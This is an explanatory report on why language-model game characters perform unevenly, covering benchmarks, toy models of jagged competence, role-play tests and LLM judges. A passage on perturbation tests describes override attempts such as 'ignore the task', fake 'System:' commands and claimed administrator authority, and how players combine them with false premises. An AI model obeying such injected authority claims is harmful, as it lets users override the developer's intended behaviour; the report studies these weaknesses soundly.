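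The cheapest models have not always improved along with the best ones. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet rose from 32.9% in version 5 to 67.6% in version 5.5, and Google's Flash line has also improved. But GPT-6 Luna did no better than GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 28.6%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was level with version 3.1, even though the older model had been used to help select the questions. All of these models are commercial services from three companies, and the exam has no results for models that run on a player's own graphics card, like the one in PUBG Ally.

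### Why abilities might be uneven

One explanation is that developers train models unevenly. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy says that reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards became a major stage of training in 2025. The model attempts problems in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, and the training reinforces what works. In the same post he adds that abilities "spike" near such areas, a remark that Dell'Acqua and colleagues also quote. A program can't easily check whether a grumpy guard stayed in character, so if Karpathy is right, such dialogue would gain less from this training. His account is plausible, but he offers it as an observation, not an experimental result.

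*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) reports experiments run in October on networks small enough to examine completely. In each round of an artificial game, the network receives four weights, each in one of five slots. Only the total weight in slot 1 matters. A high total turns a hidden switch on, a low one turns it off, and a middling one leaves it alone. When the switch is off, the next round's total is low with probability 1/2, and middling or high with probability 1/4 each. When it is on, the total is high with probability 1/2, and low or middling with probability 1/4 each. Tsiokos trained the network only to predict what came next, so it had to learn on its own to add up the weights in slot 1 and keep track of the switch.

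The average error was less than a thirtieth of the limit Tsiokos had set for success. But on some specially constructed sequences, the predicted probabilities were wrong by about 0.25, the full distance between the two sets of probabilities. The network did about as badly on these sequences as if it had the switch in the wrong position. An evaluation that reported only the average would have missed these errors.

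To find out what the network had learned, Tsiokos fitted a simple classifier to its internal state. The classifier identified the total in slot 1 with 97% to 98% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 5% to 10% for the slots the task didn't need. Misreadings were concentrated among boards whose slot 1 total was close to the border between two categories. The network had learned the quantity it needed well enough for most boards, and training did little to correct errors on the rare borderline ones.

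Giving the network the correct totals helped, but how much depended on their format. When the network received them with a separate input for each possible value, it misread at most two of the 24,435 possible boards. When it received the same totals as plain numbers, it misread between 10 and 317. In another version, the network learned to calculate the totals as a side task, and connecting that output to the prediction reduced misreadings by a factor of 1.3 to 17. A single further training step on the prediction task made previously exact totals inaccurate, unless Tsiokos prevented that step from changing the part of the network that calculated them.

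A network can therefore compute an intermediate quantity unreliably, or compute it correctly and fail to use it. In a game, the quantity might be the price a merchant quoted two sentences ago. Whether language models fail for these reasons is unknown, and Tsiokos leaves testing larger systems to future work. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple text procedure, 111 of them from the fast tier. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote down a different final answer. This suggests a similar failure, but written steps don't reliably show what happens inside a model.

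### Models that write games and models that play them

Games also show this jaggedness. Julian Togelius, who studies games and AI at New York University, pointed out in a 2026 interview that language models can write a playable game from one prompt but cannot play one. NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* quotes him on how they did when he adapted an older benchmark for them: "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them." His explanation, as summarised in Feedbagel's *NYU Researcher Explains Why AI Models Still Struggle to Play Video Games*, is that programming is a "well-behaved game" with clear rules, whereas video games require players to adapt and make decisions in real time. The benchmark appears to be *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), in which most models failed at most games, even small ones. The models tested are now more than a year old.

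Newer results are still modest, though training improves them. In *Game2Player*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted 568 browser games in November 2026 and kept 50 for testing. The model sees a screenshot and a guide to the controls, and the game pauses while it decides what to do. On the 50 unfamiliar games, a 9-billion-parameter model made 14.3% progress before the team trained it on recorded play and 31.2% afterwards. Progress measures how far a player got towards the goal. In a mining game, for example, it increases with each delivery of iron, while success requires buying a drill.

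The same training raised the model's progress from 30.0% to 53.1% on a separate set of 34 browser games, none of which was in its training data. The new score was above the published results of several commercial models. Practice at games seems to help with games in general, which fits the idea that part of the weakness comes from what developers choose to train models on.

Togelius's contrast is also less sharp than it was, because a model can play a game by writing a program that plays it. In the same project, a coding agent wrote programs that played in real time without consulting a model, and their play supplied most of the training examples. The agent could revise its programs after each failure, and the programs read the positions of visible objects directly from the game instead of interpreting the screen. Results were much worse under harder conditions. *Can Vision-Language Models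 Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026) reports an average combined score of 0.155 for 13 models across 16 games. The main difficulty was turning partial information about the game into good decisions, and recognising what was on the screen mattered less. The 13 included several light models, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the average does not measure how well today's strongest models perform.

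A character that explains a sensible plan of attack may still be unable to carry it out. KRAFTON avoids much of this problem in PUBG Ally by leaving combat to a behaviour tree. But the language model has to work out what the player wants, and even a squadmate that shoots accurately can lose a match by misunderstanding an order.

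## Why does a passed test say so little about the next conversation?

A tester who has seen a squadmate carry out ten orders will probably expect it to carry out the eleventh. Nobody can test every order, so a studio relies partly on such expectations when it decides to release the character. They can be wrong because people misjudge which abilities go together in a language model, or because the tests miss the model's weaknesses.

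### How people generalise from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this kind of inference the human generalization function. It takes a question, a model's answer to it, and another question, and returns the probability that a person who has seen the answer assigns to the model getting the other question right.

To estimate the function, the researchers asked people online how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly. They then showed them how a model had answered another question and let them revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including school subjects, law, and puzzles designed to be hard for models. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise at all, so the researchers increasingly picked pairs that seemed likely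 to change someone's mind. They also trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict from the text when people would revise. Given one pair that had changed people's minds and one that had not, it told them apart 81% of the time, so people evidently generalise in a consistent way.

People can be wrong when they use one correct answer to predict how a model will do on a similar question. Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, correctly tracked players as they swapped positions in a puzzle about a soccer match, then failed a puzzle with almost the same wording. People who saw the correct answer had become more confident that the model would solve the second puzzle.

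A more capable model can do worse in use because people trust it with more. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user who tries both may give the weaker model only arithmetic and trust the stronger one with all three kinds of question. If the three kinds are equally common, the weaker model gets everything it is given right, and the stronger one fails a third of the time. Game designers do something similar when they let a character hand out quests because it chatted well in trials.

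Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models by how well people's expectations would match their performance. For each question, the score is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's confidence that it will, and α is the weight on wrong answers. They averaged this and divided by the highest possible average, so that scores run from 0 to 1. Someone who uses a model whenever they are more than 50% confident has an α of 1. On that setting GPT-4 came first with 0.569, and the small model Alpaca 7B came last with 0.466. Someone who insists on 99% confidence has an α of 99, and there the order reversed, with 0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for Alpaca.

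The reversal is a weak result, though it is often the part people remember. With α at 99, the score is close to the average doubt people would have had about the questions a model got wrong, so the two models differ by about one percentage point of doubt. The comparison also used BERT in place of people, on 500 sampled pairs of questions. A safer reading is that GPT-4's failures were about as hard to anticipate as those of a much weaker model. A studio that pays for a better model should get fewer failures, but its testers may be no better at guessing where the remaining ones are.

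A later paper, *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024), proposes that people guess wrong because they expect a model to find hard what humans find hard. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of a set of 414 school mathematics problems, compared with 67% for people, and its successes had no correlation with how difficult people found a problem. Participants still expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard, although the effect was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's answers.

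The next experiment is more relevant to games. Participants assigned 60 problems to either humans or an AI and saw the result each time. Humans were better on one marked set of problems and the AI on the other, so the best policy was to split the work. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up giving it both sets. When the same system appeared as a neutral "black box", only 15% did. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. But a game character has a name, a face, a voice and a life story, and if a human manner encourages this mistake, testers of such characters will find it hard to avoid.

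In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures were either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid real money to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error and 21 after five. The researchers expected errors on easy diagrams to lower bids more, but the average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be chance.

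People may therefore cope with jaggedness when its pattern is simple and shown to them, as it was here, but a conversation with a blacksmith character isn't sorted by difficulty. None of these experiments repeats the model comparison using current models, and all the participants were members of the public. Professional testers might do better, but these studies didn't test that.

### A bridge with uneven spans

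Even a tester with realistic expectations of a language model can't see where it is weak. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) uses a deliberately simple mathematical model to work out the consequences.

In a simple model, every possible question is a point on a line, with similar questions close together. The correct answer is a number that varies randomly along the line, and the variance of the change between any two questions equals the distance between them. The closer two questions are, the more similar their answers tend to be.

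At some points on the line, the AI has the correct answer. These known points are scattered at random, with an average of λ per unit of length. For a question between two known points, the AI draws a straight line from one known answer to the other and reads off a value. If the gap has length X and the question is a distance d from its left end, the expected squared error is

d(X − d) / X

This is zero at both ends of the gap and rises to X/4 in the middle. Its average across the gap is X/6, so wider gaps are worse throughout.

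Gans illustrates the consequence with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. Someone walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. The walker's average is higher because it weights each span by its length, while the engineer counts each span once. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

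The effect is larger when the points are scattered at random. The average gap between points is 1/λ. The distance from a randomly chosen question to the next known point on the right also averages 1/λ, because the points are placed independently of one another. The same is true on the left, so the gap around the question averages 2/λ.

The formal derivation gives the same answer. Gap lengths have the probability density λe^(−λx), and a random question lands in a gap with a probability proportional to the gap's length. Multiplying the density by x and rescaling it to total 1 gives λ²xe^(−λx), the density for the length of the gap the question lands in, which has a mean of 2/λ. Since the average error in a gap is a sixth of its length, a random question has an expected error of 1/(3λ). Averaging over gaps instead would give 1/(6λ), half as much.

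If the developer trains a better model with twice as many known points, the bridge's spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, the engineer's average to 2.5, and the walker's to 3.4. Both averages have halved, so the walker's is still 1.36 times the engineer's. Adding known points in this way lowers the error everywhere but leaves it just as uneven. In general, the ratio of the two averages is 1 + CV², where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. CV is 3/5 for the bridge and 1 for randomly scattered points, however many there are.

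That holds only if the new points fall as haphazardly as the old ones. A developer who knew where the gaps were could do much better. If the spans are 2 and 8 metres long, adding a pylon in the middle of the longer one lowers the walker's average from 6.8 metres to 3.6. Adding it in the middle of the shorter one lowers that average only to 6.6. The engineer's average is 3.3 metres in both cases, so it can't be used to choose between the two repairs.

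According to Gans, extra thinking at the time of the question also makes errors more even, because it acts as a further noisy clue to the answer. If the noise in that clue has a variance of 1, the expected error falls from 2 to 0.67 in the middle of the 8-metre span, and from 0.5 to 0.33 in the middle of the 2-metre span. The expected error in the middle of the long span is then twice that of the short span, down from four times.

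### The merchant who sells a sword

Suppose a merchant character in a game makes a mistake in 2% of exchanges about plain purchases and 8% of exchanges about bargains. A studio that writes equal numbers of test questions for the two topics will measure a failure rate of 5%. If players bargain four times as often as they simply buy, they will see a failure rate of 6.8%.

The studio could avoid that error by drawing its test questions from what players actually type. Gans notes that a test sampled the same way as real use already gives the wide gaps their proper weight. Before release, though, a studio has only its own playtesters' messages. Even with an accurate average, it can't know which questions the character will fail on.

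Suppose the tester asks what the sword costs, what two swords cost, and what the merchant would pay for an old shield, and gets three good answers. Traders in fantasy stories answer such questions all the time, so the model probably has known points close by. A player then asks what the sword costs if the merchant takes the shield for 15 coins and also honours the 5-coin discount he promised earlier. The right answer is 20. Each part of the question resembles one the merchant has handled, but the combination may be far from any known point. The passed tests are evidence about questions similar to the ones asked, and the tester can't tell how similar a new question has to be.

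*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) reports a test of 46 models on "cousin prompts", which differ from one another only in small details. Models often followed the instructions in one version but not in another, much as they did in the exam of easy questions in the previous section.

### What changes when players aim for the gaps

Conversations vary in far more than one dimension. A message has a subject, a tone and a length, and it follows a history that is different for every player. In several dimensions, each known point sits in its own cell instead of between two gaps, and a random question is still more likely to land in a large cell than a small one. The bias therefore remains, but the error exactly doubles only in one dimension.

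Coverage is also unlikely to be random, as Gans's model assumes. Training text may contain far more tavern scenes than scenes in which someone returns a shield for a partial refund. If real gaps vary more than random ones, the penalty is more than double, and if developers have been filling the worst gaps, it is less than double. Gans derives these results from assumptions and has not measured the gaps in any actual language model. He also uses squared error, which suits a price better than a gate that is either open or shut. His model explains why a tester's average can be too optimistic, but a studio can't use it to calculate its own failure rate.

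The assumption that questions arrive at random fits games least well. In Gans's own account, people learning to use an AI tool work out where it fails and stop using it there. A player may instead seek out the failures, because it is fun to confuse a merchant and profitable to get free swords from one. The stage directions in Where Winds Meet are an example.

A later version of the paper, Gans's *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), drops the random questions and gives a rule for companies choosing an AI system. Losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when the company most often gives the system the tasks it handles worst. Players who share exploits deliberately create this situation in a game.

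In the original model, the longest of 100 randomly sized gaps is on average 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2, times as long as the average gap. A player who finds the middle of it faces an expected error of 1.3/λ, almost four times that of a player who asks at random and almost eight times the figure from averaging over gaps. A better language model also helps less here. With ten times as many known points, the average gap shrinks to a tenth of its length, but the longest shrinks only to about a seventh. Finding the longest gap may take a long search, but one player can find it and post the result for the rest.

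### Which changes break a right answer

The line in this model does not define what makes two questions close. An experiment from August 2026 suggests that the number of differing words is a poor guide. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered 100 school mathematics problems in seven ways, at up to five levels each. A language model wrote the variants, and automatic checks removed about a fifth of them, leaving 4,473 tests.

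Six kinds of alteration left the correct answer unchanged. For each, the table gives the collapse point, the lowest level at which a model's accuracy fell below 80% of its accuracy on the original problems. A dash means the model's accuracy never fell that far.

| Alteration | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | – | – | – | – |
| Misspellings and garbled text | – | – | – | 2 |
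| Changed layout | – | – | – | – |
| Irrelevant sentences | – | – | 1 | – |
| Padding on the same topic | – | – | 3 | – |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

No model's performance collapsed when questions were paraphrased, even heavily. This suggests that a character that passes a test will usually still cope when players reword the question. The merchant's difficulty with the discount is different, because the player has changed the right answer.

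Conflicting instructions were the only one of the six that made every model fail. They left the problem unchanged but added text that pushed the model towards a different task or method. The lowest level added a mild suggestion containing a word like "perhaps". Higher levels added, in order, a hint at the wrong operation, an instruction to ignore the task, a command marked "System:", and a claim to administrator authority. Players try all of these on game characters, whose persona prompts also compete with whatever the player types. The two strongest models failed only at the top level. GPT-4o mini failed at the hint, which is about as forceful as a player remarking that merchants in this town normally charge half the price.

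Small models have different weaknesses. In Golsefid's tests, Phi-4-mini was the least accurate on the original problems but handled the irrelevant sentences and padding that GPT-4o mini could not. A studio that switches from one small model to another can't assume the new one will have the same weaknesses.

The seventh alteration made a problem impossible to answer, so the right response was to refuse or to point out what was wrong. Its five levels are different reasons why there is no answer. The remarks to a merchant in the table are invented examples of what the equivalent might be in a game.

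| Why there is no answer | How often the models recognised it | A player's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Essential information is missing | 92–95% | "What do I owe you?" (with no purchase on record) |
| The evidence is made up | 78–90% | "The guild's letter says I get a discount." |
| Nobody can know yet | 36–74% | "What will swords cost next spring?" |
| A person or thing is made up | 33–67% | "I've brought the moonstone you asked for." |
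| The premise is impossible | 7–8% for three models, 47% for Phi-4-mini | "I killed you last night, so the shop is mine." |

When a problem had an impossible premise, the models usually did the arithmetic and returned a number. Golsefid describes this as a failure shared by every model, which is slightly too broad, because Phi-4-mini was by far the best at handling impossible premises, despite being the weakest of the four at ordinary problems. The instructions may have contributed, because they told each model to return a final number in a fixed format. That can't be the whole explanation, since the same models nearly always objected when information was missing.

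The percentages are not reliable estimates for games. The tests included 389 unanswerable problems, an average of fewer than 80 of each kind, and a language model graded the responses. All four models date from 2024 or 2025 and are older than those in the exam of easy questions. The models also answered only single questions about school mathematics and did not play a character.

Playing a character could make a model more likely to accept a player's false premises, since a merchant in a fantasy game is supposed to go along with some nonsense. Certain false premises are also harder to detect. The conversation alone is enough for the model to reject a claim that the merchant was killed last night, but not a false claim that he asked for a moonstone.

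Golsefid also applied only one kind of alteration at a time. A player can easily combine two by typing that an administrator has confirmed the moonstone's delivery and that the merchant must now pay the reward. A studio could test the false claim of delivery and the fake authority separately, see the merchant resist both, and still not know what he would do if one message contained both.

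## How well do models play a character, and who decides whether they did?

Suppose the merchant answers that combined message in a suitably gruff voice. He says that no administrator gives him orders and that he won't pay for a moonstone he hasn't seen. Then he adds that his brother stole it, which the player was not supposed to learn for another ten hours. One tester might pass the reply for its voice and its firmness about the reward, while another might fail it for spoiling the plot.

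Playing a character takes several skills at once. The character has to sound right, stay in role, know only what it should, remember what has happened, act consistently with the state of the game world and advance the plot. Some characters also have to be convincingly unpleasant. Researchers have tested most of these skills, and models are better at some than others.

### Voice and staying in role

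Many role-play tests use famous characters from novels and films, but a model trained on thousands of pages about Harry Potter may be repeating them instead of following the description in its prompt. The same model might do worse as a blacksmith whom a studio invented last month. Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, tried to separate acting from recall by replacing the played character's name with a placeholder throughout the prompt, then putting the name back before grading the answers.

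Hiding the character's name had a small effect. On CharacterEval, a Chinese benchmark with 77 characters and scores from 1 to 5, GPT-4o's average for consistency with the character fell from 2.88 to 2.79. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 3.25 to 3.23, and Llama 3.1 405B rose very slightly. Only GPT-4o's drop was statistically significant. On a second benchmark, a grading model more often chose the answers written with the name. Peng and Chen conclude that names hide a model's true ability, but these results better support the weaker claim that a famous name sometimes helps a little. The method may also understate the effect because it leaves other names in place, so a model can probably still identify Harry Potter from mentions of Ron and Hermione.

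*PersonaArena* (Shi, Lian and colleagues, 2026) avoids famous characters. Its 1,000 profiles describe ordinary people, with jobs, values, interests and experiences, and were generated from blog posts by a language model. The model under test plays one of these people in a scene with two or three others played by Qwen3-32B. Three grading models then score eight qualities from 1 to 5.

GPT-5.1 had the highest average, 3.96, and Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, had the lowest, 3.09. Qwen3-1.7B trailed GPT-4.1, which nearly matched GPT-5.1 overall, by 0.7 points on both accurate knowledge of the character and emotional expression, but by 1.3 on adapting to events in the scene. Each run used only ten profiles, so small differences mean little. However, a studio that moves to a smaller model may find that its character still knows his biography but copes badly when a player does something odd.

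There is less evidence about unpleasant characters. Shi and colleagues chose not to consider whether a model should be able to play harmful or "evil" people convincingly. Mian and colleagues describe a prototype in which short personality prompts could not cover every situation, and GPT filled the gaps with violence that the designers had not intended. Neither source measures how often a villain comes out too gentle or an ordinary character too cruel.

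### Knowing the right things and remembering them

A character also has to act as if it doesn't know most of what its model was trained on. Zhao Dali failed to do this when he brought up the history of tomatoes.

*Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2026) divides a reply into four steps and tests each one. The model has to keep to the persona in the prompt, pick out the part relevant to the conversation, stay within what the character could know at that point in the story, and turn the result into natural speech. To test the third step, the researchers ended a conversation with a question the character could not answer, such as one about a later event in the novel. One score measured whether the reply gave away the answer, and another measured whether the character handled the question sensibly, for instance by admitting uncertainty instead of making something up.

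The table gives average scores out of 10 across English and Chinese for models given an ordinary written persona. The first two models have 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, and GLM-4.7 is much larger.

| Skill | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping to the persona supplied | 7.08 | 8.07 | 8.31 |
| Picking out the relevant part | 7.35 | 8.42 | 8.60 |
| Staying within the character's knowledge | 7.30 | 7.84 | 7.87 |
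| Speaking coherently and naturally | 5.93 | 7.45 | 7.65 |

The larger Qwen model spoke much better than the smaller one but was only slightly better at staying within the character's knowledge, and GLM-4.7 was barely better than the larger Qwen model at that skill. In English, Qwen3-8B scored 8.85 for not giving away the answer and 6.63 for handling the question, so it lost points mostly for what it said instead of the answer.

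Wang and colleagues rewrote the prompt, reorganising the persona into traits and situations and adding instructions for using them. This raised Qwen3-8B's overall average from 7.95 to 8.12, level with much larger models, but its score for staying within the character's knowledge only rose from 7.84 to 7.85. A studio that looked only at the overall score might assume the character had also become less likely to reveal spoilers.

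All these tests use single replies, so they don't measure what happens as a conversation gets longer. Mian and colleagues report that characters routinely contradict themselves within a session and lose track of the story between sessions. The systems they surveyed used summaries, separate short-term and long-term memory, and retrieval of old text, but none kept a character consistent across many sessions.

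### Respecting the world state and advancing the plot

Some mistakes about the world state are easy to detect because a program can calculate the right answer. In *RPGBENCH*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2025) had models run small text games with explicit rules. Each event had a condition for starting, a condition for succeeding, and effects on numbers such as a character's trust in the player. In each of ten rounds, the model listed the events, narrated them, offered the player three actions and updated the numbers. A simulated player chose one of the actions at random. Code checked the events and numbers, and GPT-4o graded qualities such as how interesting the story was.

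Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest interest score of the eight models, 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 11% of its rounds were free of rule errors. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.54 for interest, and 77% of its rounds were free of rule errors. Claude had the lowest error rate, about 6%, for deciding which events could happen and whether they succeeded. But it left about 31% of the numbers wrong afterwards, and a round with even one wrong number counts as wrong.

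People who read a sample of the games gave Claude and Gemini the same score for interest, 0.86. The difference in storytelling may therefore reflect GPT-4o's preferences, so it isn't clear that the best storyteller also made the most rule errors. The rule errors themselves don't depend on anyone's preferences. All eight models are now old.

*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, August 2026) describes a much longer test, which turned plot summaries of 100 films from 18 genres into interactive stories. The model acts as a narrator who describes the world and speaks for everyone in it, while the player plays one character, such as Tony Stark in *Iron Man*. Narrating is a bigger job than playing one merchant, but it involves the same skills.

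Each story comes with three lists. The first contains an average of about 17 facts that are true at the start, such as that Stark has not begun building armour. The second contains about 15 plot steps in order. The third contains about 12 commitments, which are rules the story must keep. A commitment can be something that must stay true for a while (the player remains undercover until exposed), an order of events (the alliance comes before the betrayal) or a goal (the player obtains the evidence). Language models drafted the lists, and experts reviewed them all and corrected or regenerated the faulty ones.

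The player is also a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It is prompted to be difficult by acting suspicious, impatient or mischievous, or by looking for exploits. It has to stay inside the story and can't ask for the hidden instructions. It sees only the conversation, so it can't use spoilers. It might accuse a suspect before there is any evidence, try to reach a later scene too early, or ask for something absurd. In one example, Stark announces on the first turn that he is putting on his armour and flying away. The narrator should refuse and give a reason within the story, and it fails if it describes him taking off.

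The player writes up to 50 words per turn and the narrator up to 150. The narrator's prompt contains the current facts, the commitments, the current plot step and an instruction not to accept things the player has made up. Gemini 2.5 Flash then checks whether the reply contradicts a fact, breaks a commitment or ignores what the player did. The narrator may block an action but must acknowledge it. A second check reviews any fault the first one finds. If it confirms the fault, the run ends. Otherwise, the program adds new facts, removes those that are no longer true, and records any progress. A run succeeds if the player reaches every required goal, and it lasts at most 100 turns.

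Ma and colleagues ran six models through all 100 stories. The last three columns of the table show the percentage of runs with each fault. A run can count in more than one column because a single reply may contain several faults.

| Model | Average turns | Plot progress | Commitments met | Fact contradicted | Commitment broken | Player ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 9.9% | 11.2% | 40% | 24% | 31% |
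| GPT-4o mini | 24.8 | 10.6% | 10.9% | 64% | 32% | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.8 | 13.2% | 10.6% | 68% | 33% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 15.4% | 13.4% | 55% | 32% | 23% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7.9 | 12.1% | 10.4% | 65% | 47% | 12% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.9 | 10.3% | 5.2% | 66% | 54% | 11% |

After 20 turns, 42% of GPT-5.2's runs were still free of faults, the best result of any model. We would expect this if about 4% of replies contained a fault. A tester who read single exchanges would find nearly all of them acceptable, yet most conversations went wrong within 20 turns. Of all 600 runs, 3.5% reached turn 100 without a detected fault, and only a few achieved every goal.

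Lasting longer and advancing the plot were different skills. GPT-5.2 lasted twice as long as DeepSeek-V3.2 but did not get as far through the story. It seems to have avoided contradictions partly by letting less happen.

A model that lasts longer has more chances to make each kind of mistake, so dividing the fault columns by the number of turns played gives a fairer comparison. The newer model, GPT-5.2, contradicted a fact about half as often as GPT-4o mini (1.2 times per 100 turns against 2.6) but ignored the player about twice as often (0.9 against 0.4). This may be partly because the narrator's prompt ranked advancing the plot above carrying out the player's wishes, and GPT-5.2 may have followed that instruction more closely.

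Many of the faults were basic. In the *Alien* story, Dallas was supposed to be on the bridge, but the narrator placed him in a doorway without explaining how he got there. In *From Russia with Love*, the player sent a message and the narrator described him deleting it unsent. In *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, Indiana Jones revealed his fear of snakes too early. The narrator's prompt included the relevant facts and commitments, so supplying the world state does not guarantee that a model will stay consistent with it.

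The difficult player only partly explains this. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a cooperative player instead, the average run lengthened from 22 turns to 46. The share of runs with a broken commitment fell from 26% to 9%, but the share with a contradicted fact fell only from 60% to 56%. Because the cooperative runs were about twice as long, contradictions came later and the number per turn fell by about half.

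Adding HiAgent, a memory system that summarises earlier events, reduced the share of runs with a broken commitment from 26% to 4%, but raised the share in which the narrator ignored the player from 13% to 38%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the summaries lost the detail of what the player had just done. A studio that added such a memory and retested only the plot would wrongly conclude that it had fixed the character.

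A person also narrated *Iron Man* for the difficult player. The person reached all 13 plot steps and every required goal in 19 turns without a conflict, and in a second session kept going for 100 turns. GPT-5.2 lasted 73 turns on the same story but completed only one step. The human result shows that the task is possible, but one person and one story are too few to show how well people would usually do. The six models tested are no longer the strongest available.

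### How a language model grades a performance

A few lines of code can serve as the test oracle for the numbers in a rule-based game. Nobody can write such a program to check whether a character sounds gruff, and paying people to read every conversation is slow and expensive, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output.

The judge's prompt usually contains the persona, the conversation, a question, a description of what earns each score, and a format for the answer. The question can take several forms. Yu and colleagues asked the judge to rate interest from 1 to 5, but for factual consistency they had it mark each fact in a list about the character as supported, contradicted or not mentioned. The score was the number of supported facts divided by the number supported or contradicted. Facts that were not mentioned did not count, so a character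 who got one fact right and never mentioned the others would get full marks.

Peng and Chen instead showed a judge two replies and asked which fitted the character better. Because a judge's choice can depend on which reply comes first, they asked again with the order swapped and counted a win only if the same reply won both times.

Someone also has to decide which qualities matter. In *Evaluating Quality of Gaming Narratives Co-created with AI*, Valdivia and Burelli (2025) asked ten specialists in game writing and AI-generated stories to rate the importance of 23 qualities from 1 to 5 and predict how each would affect players' satisfaction. Grammar, fluency, style and following the writer's instructions had a median rating of 5. Consistency got 4, avoiding unsupported information 3.5, and avoiding offensive content only 3. The specialists still classed the last two as "must-haves", which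 players don't praise when present but are annoyed to find missing. In their comments, they also asked for a distinctive voice and a good fit with the genre.

These results come from a first round with a small panel, and the study did not test whether a judge can measure any of the qualities. The list also needs adapting for games, because it comes from research on evaluating stories. A measure that rewards the absence of rudeness would penalise a model for playing Darth Vader well. The list also doesn't cover whether events in the game match what a character says, such as whether a gate opens after a guard says it will.

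### Checking the judge against people

To check whether a judge can be trusted, researchers have people grade some of the same output and calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means that the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship. Correlation does not show whether the judge is too generous overall. If people give four replies 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge gives them 5, 6, 7 and 8, the correlation is 1 although every mark is three points too high. Wang and colleagues corrected for this by having one bilingual annotator rate 800 examples and rescaling the judge's marks to match, so their scores are calibrated to that person's standards.

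Shi and colleagues combined three judges and used a fourth model to settle serious disagreements. The panel's overall correlation with human ratings was 0.683, which means its scores accounted for a little under half of the variation in the human ones (0.683 squared is 0.47). The individual judges' correlations ranged from 0.330 to 0.669, so choosing a good judge made far more difference than adding others to it. Qwen3-32B alone was closer to the human ratings than the panel on four of the eight qualities, which makes Shi and colleagues' description of the panel as consistently closer too generous.

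They also trained Qwen3-8B on the performances the judges rated highest, which raised its average score by about 28%, past GPT-4.1's. Because the same judging system picked the training examples and graded the result, some of the gain may come from the model learning to produce what these judges rate highly rather than playing characters better.

Yu and colleagues found much weaker agreement between the judge and people. For factual consistency, the correlation was 0.13, compared with 0.71 between different people. For interest, the figures were 0.14 and 0.51. The exact values are unreliable because the correlations compare the average scores of only eight models, and because people gave the facts one overall rating while the judge checked each fact separately. On personality, even the people disagreed with each other, with a correlation of −0.31, so a judge has no clear standard to meet,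 and using a better model would not provide one.

Narrow questions seem to work better. When experts reviewed 100 final results from the film stories, they disputed only four of the auditor's findings, all of them borderline contradictions of fact. The auditor had to compare the reply with a list of facts, not rate qualities such as charm. Auditors still differed in strictness. When three different auditors graded GPT-4o mini as narrator, the share of runs with a broken commitment ranged from 26% to 41%. The experts' review is also better evidence about false alarms than about misses, because a contradiction that the auditor overlooked early in a run would not appear in the final result.

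A more basic test is whether a judge can tell characters apart. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 28,565 short exchanges from English novels, Chinese scripts and educational videos. The judge sees two turns of dialogue, is told who speaks first, and has to choose the second speaker from four or five candidates. In the fiction, the wrong candidates have profiles similar to the right one's. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, while people averaged 90.8%.

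In one exchange, Harry Potter wonders privately why Ron doesn't understand him, and the next speaker tells Harry that he is getting obsessed with Malfoy. A later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro put the probability that the speaker was Hermione at 75% and Ron at 10%, because the reply sounded too measured for Ron. It gave more weight to speaking style than to the plain clue that Harry was talking to Ron.

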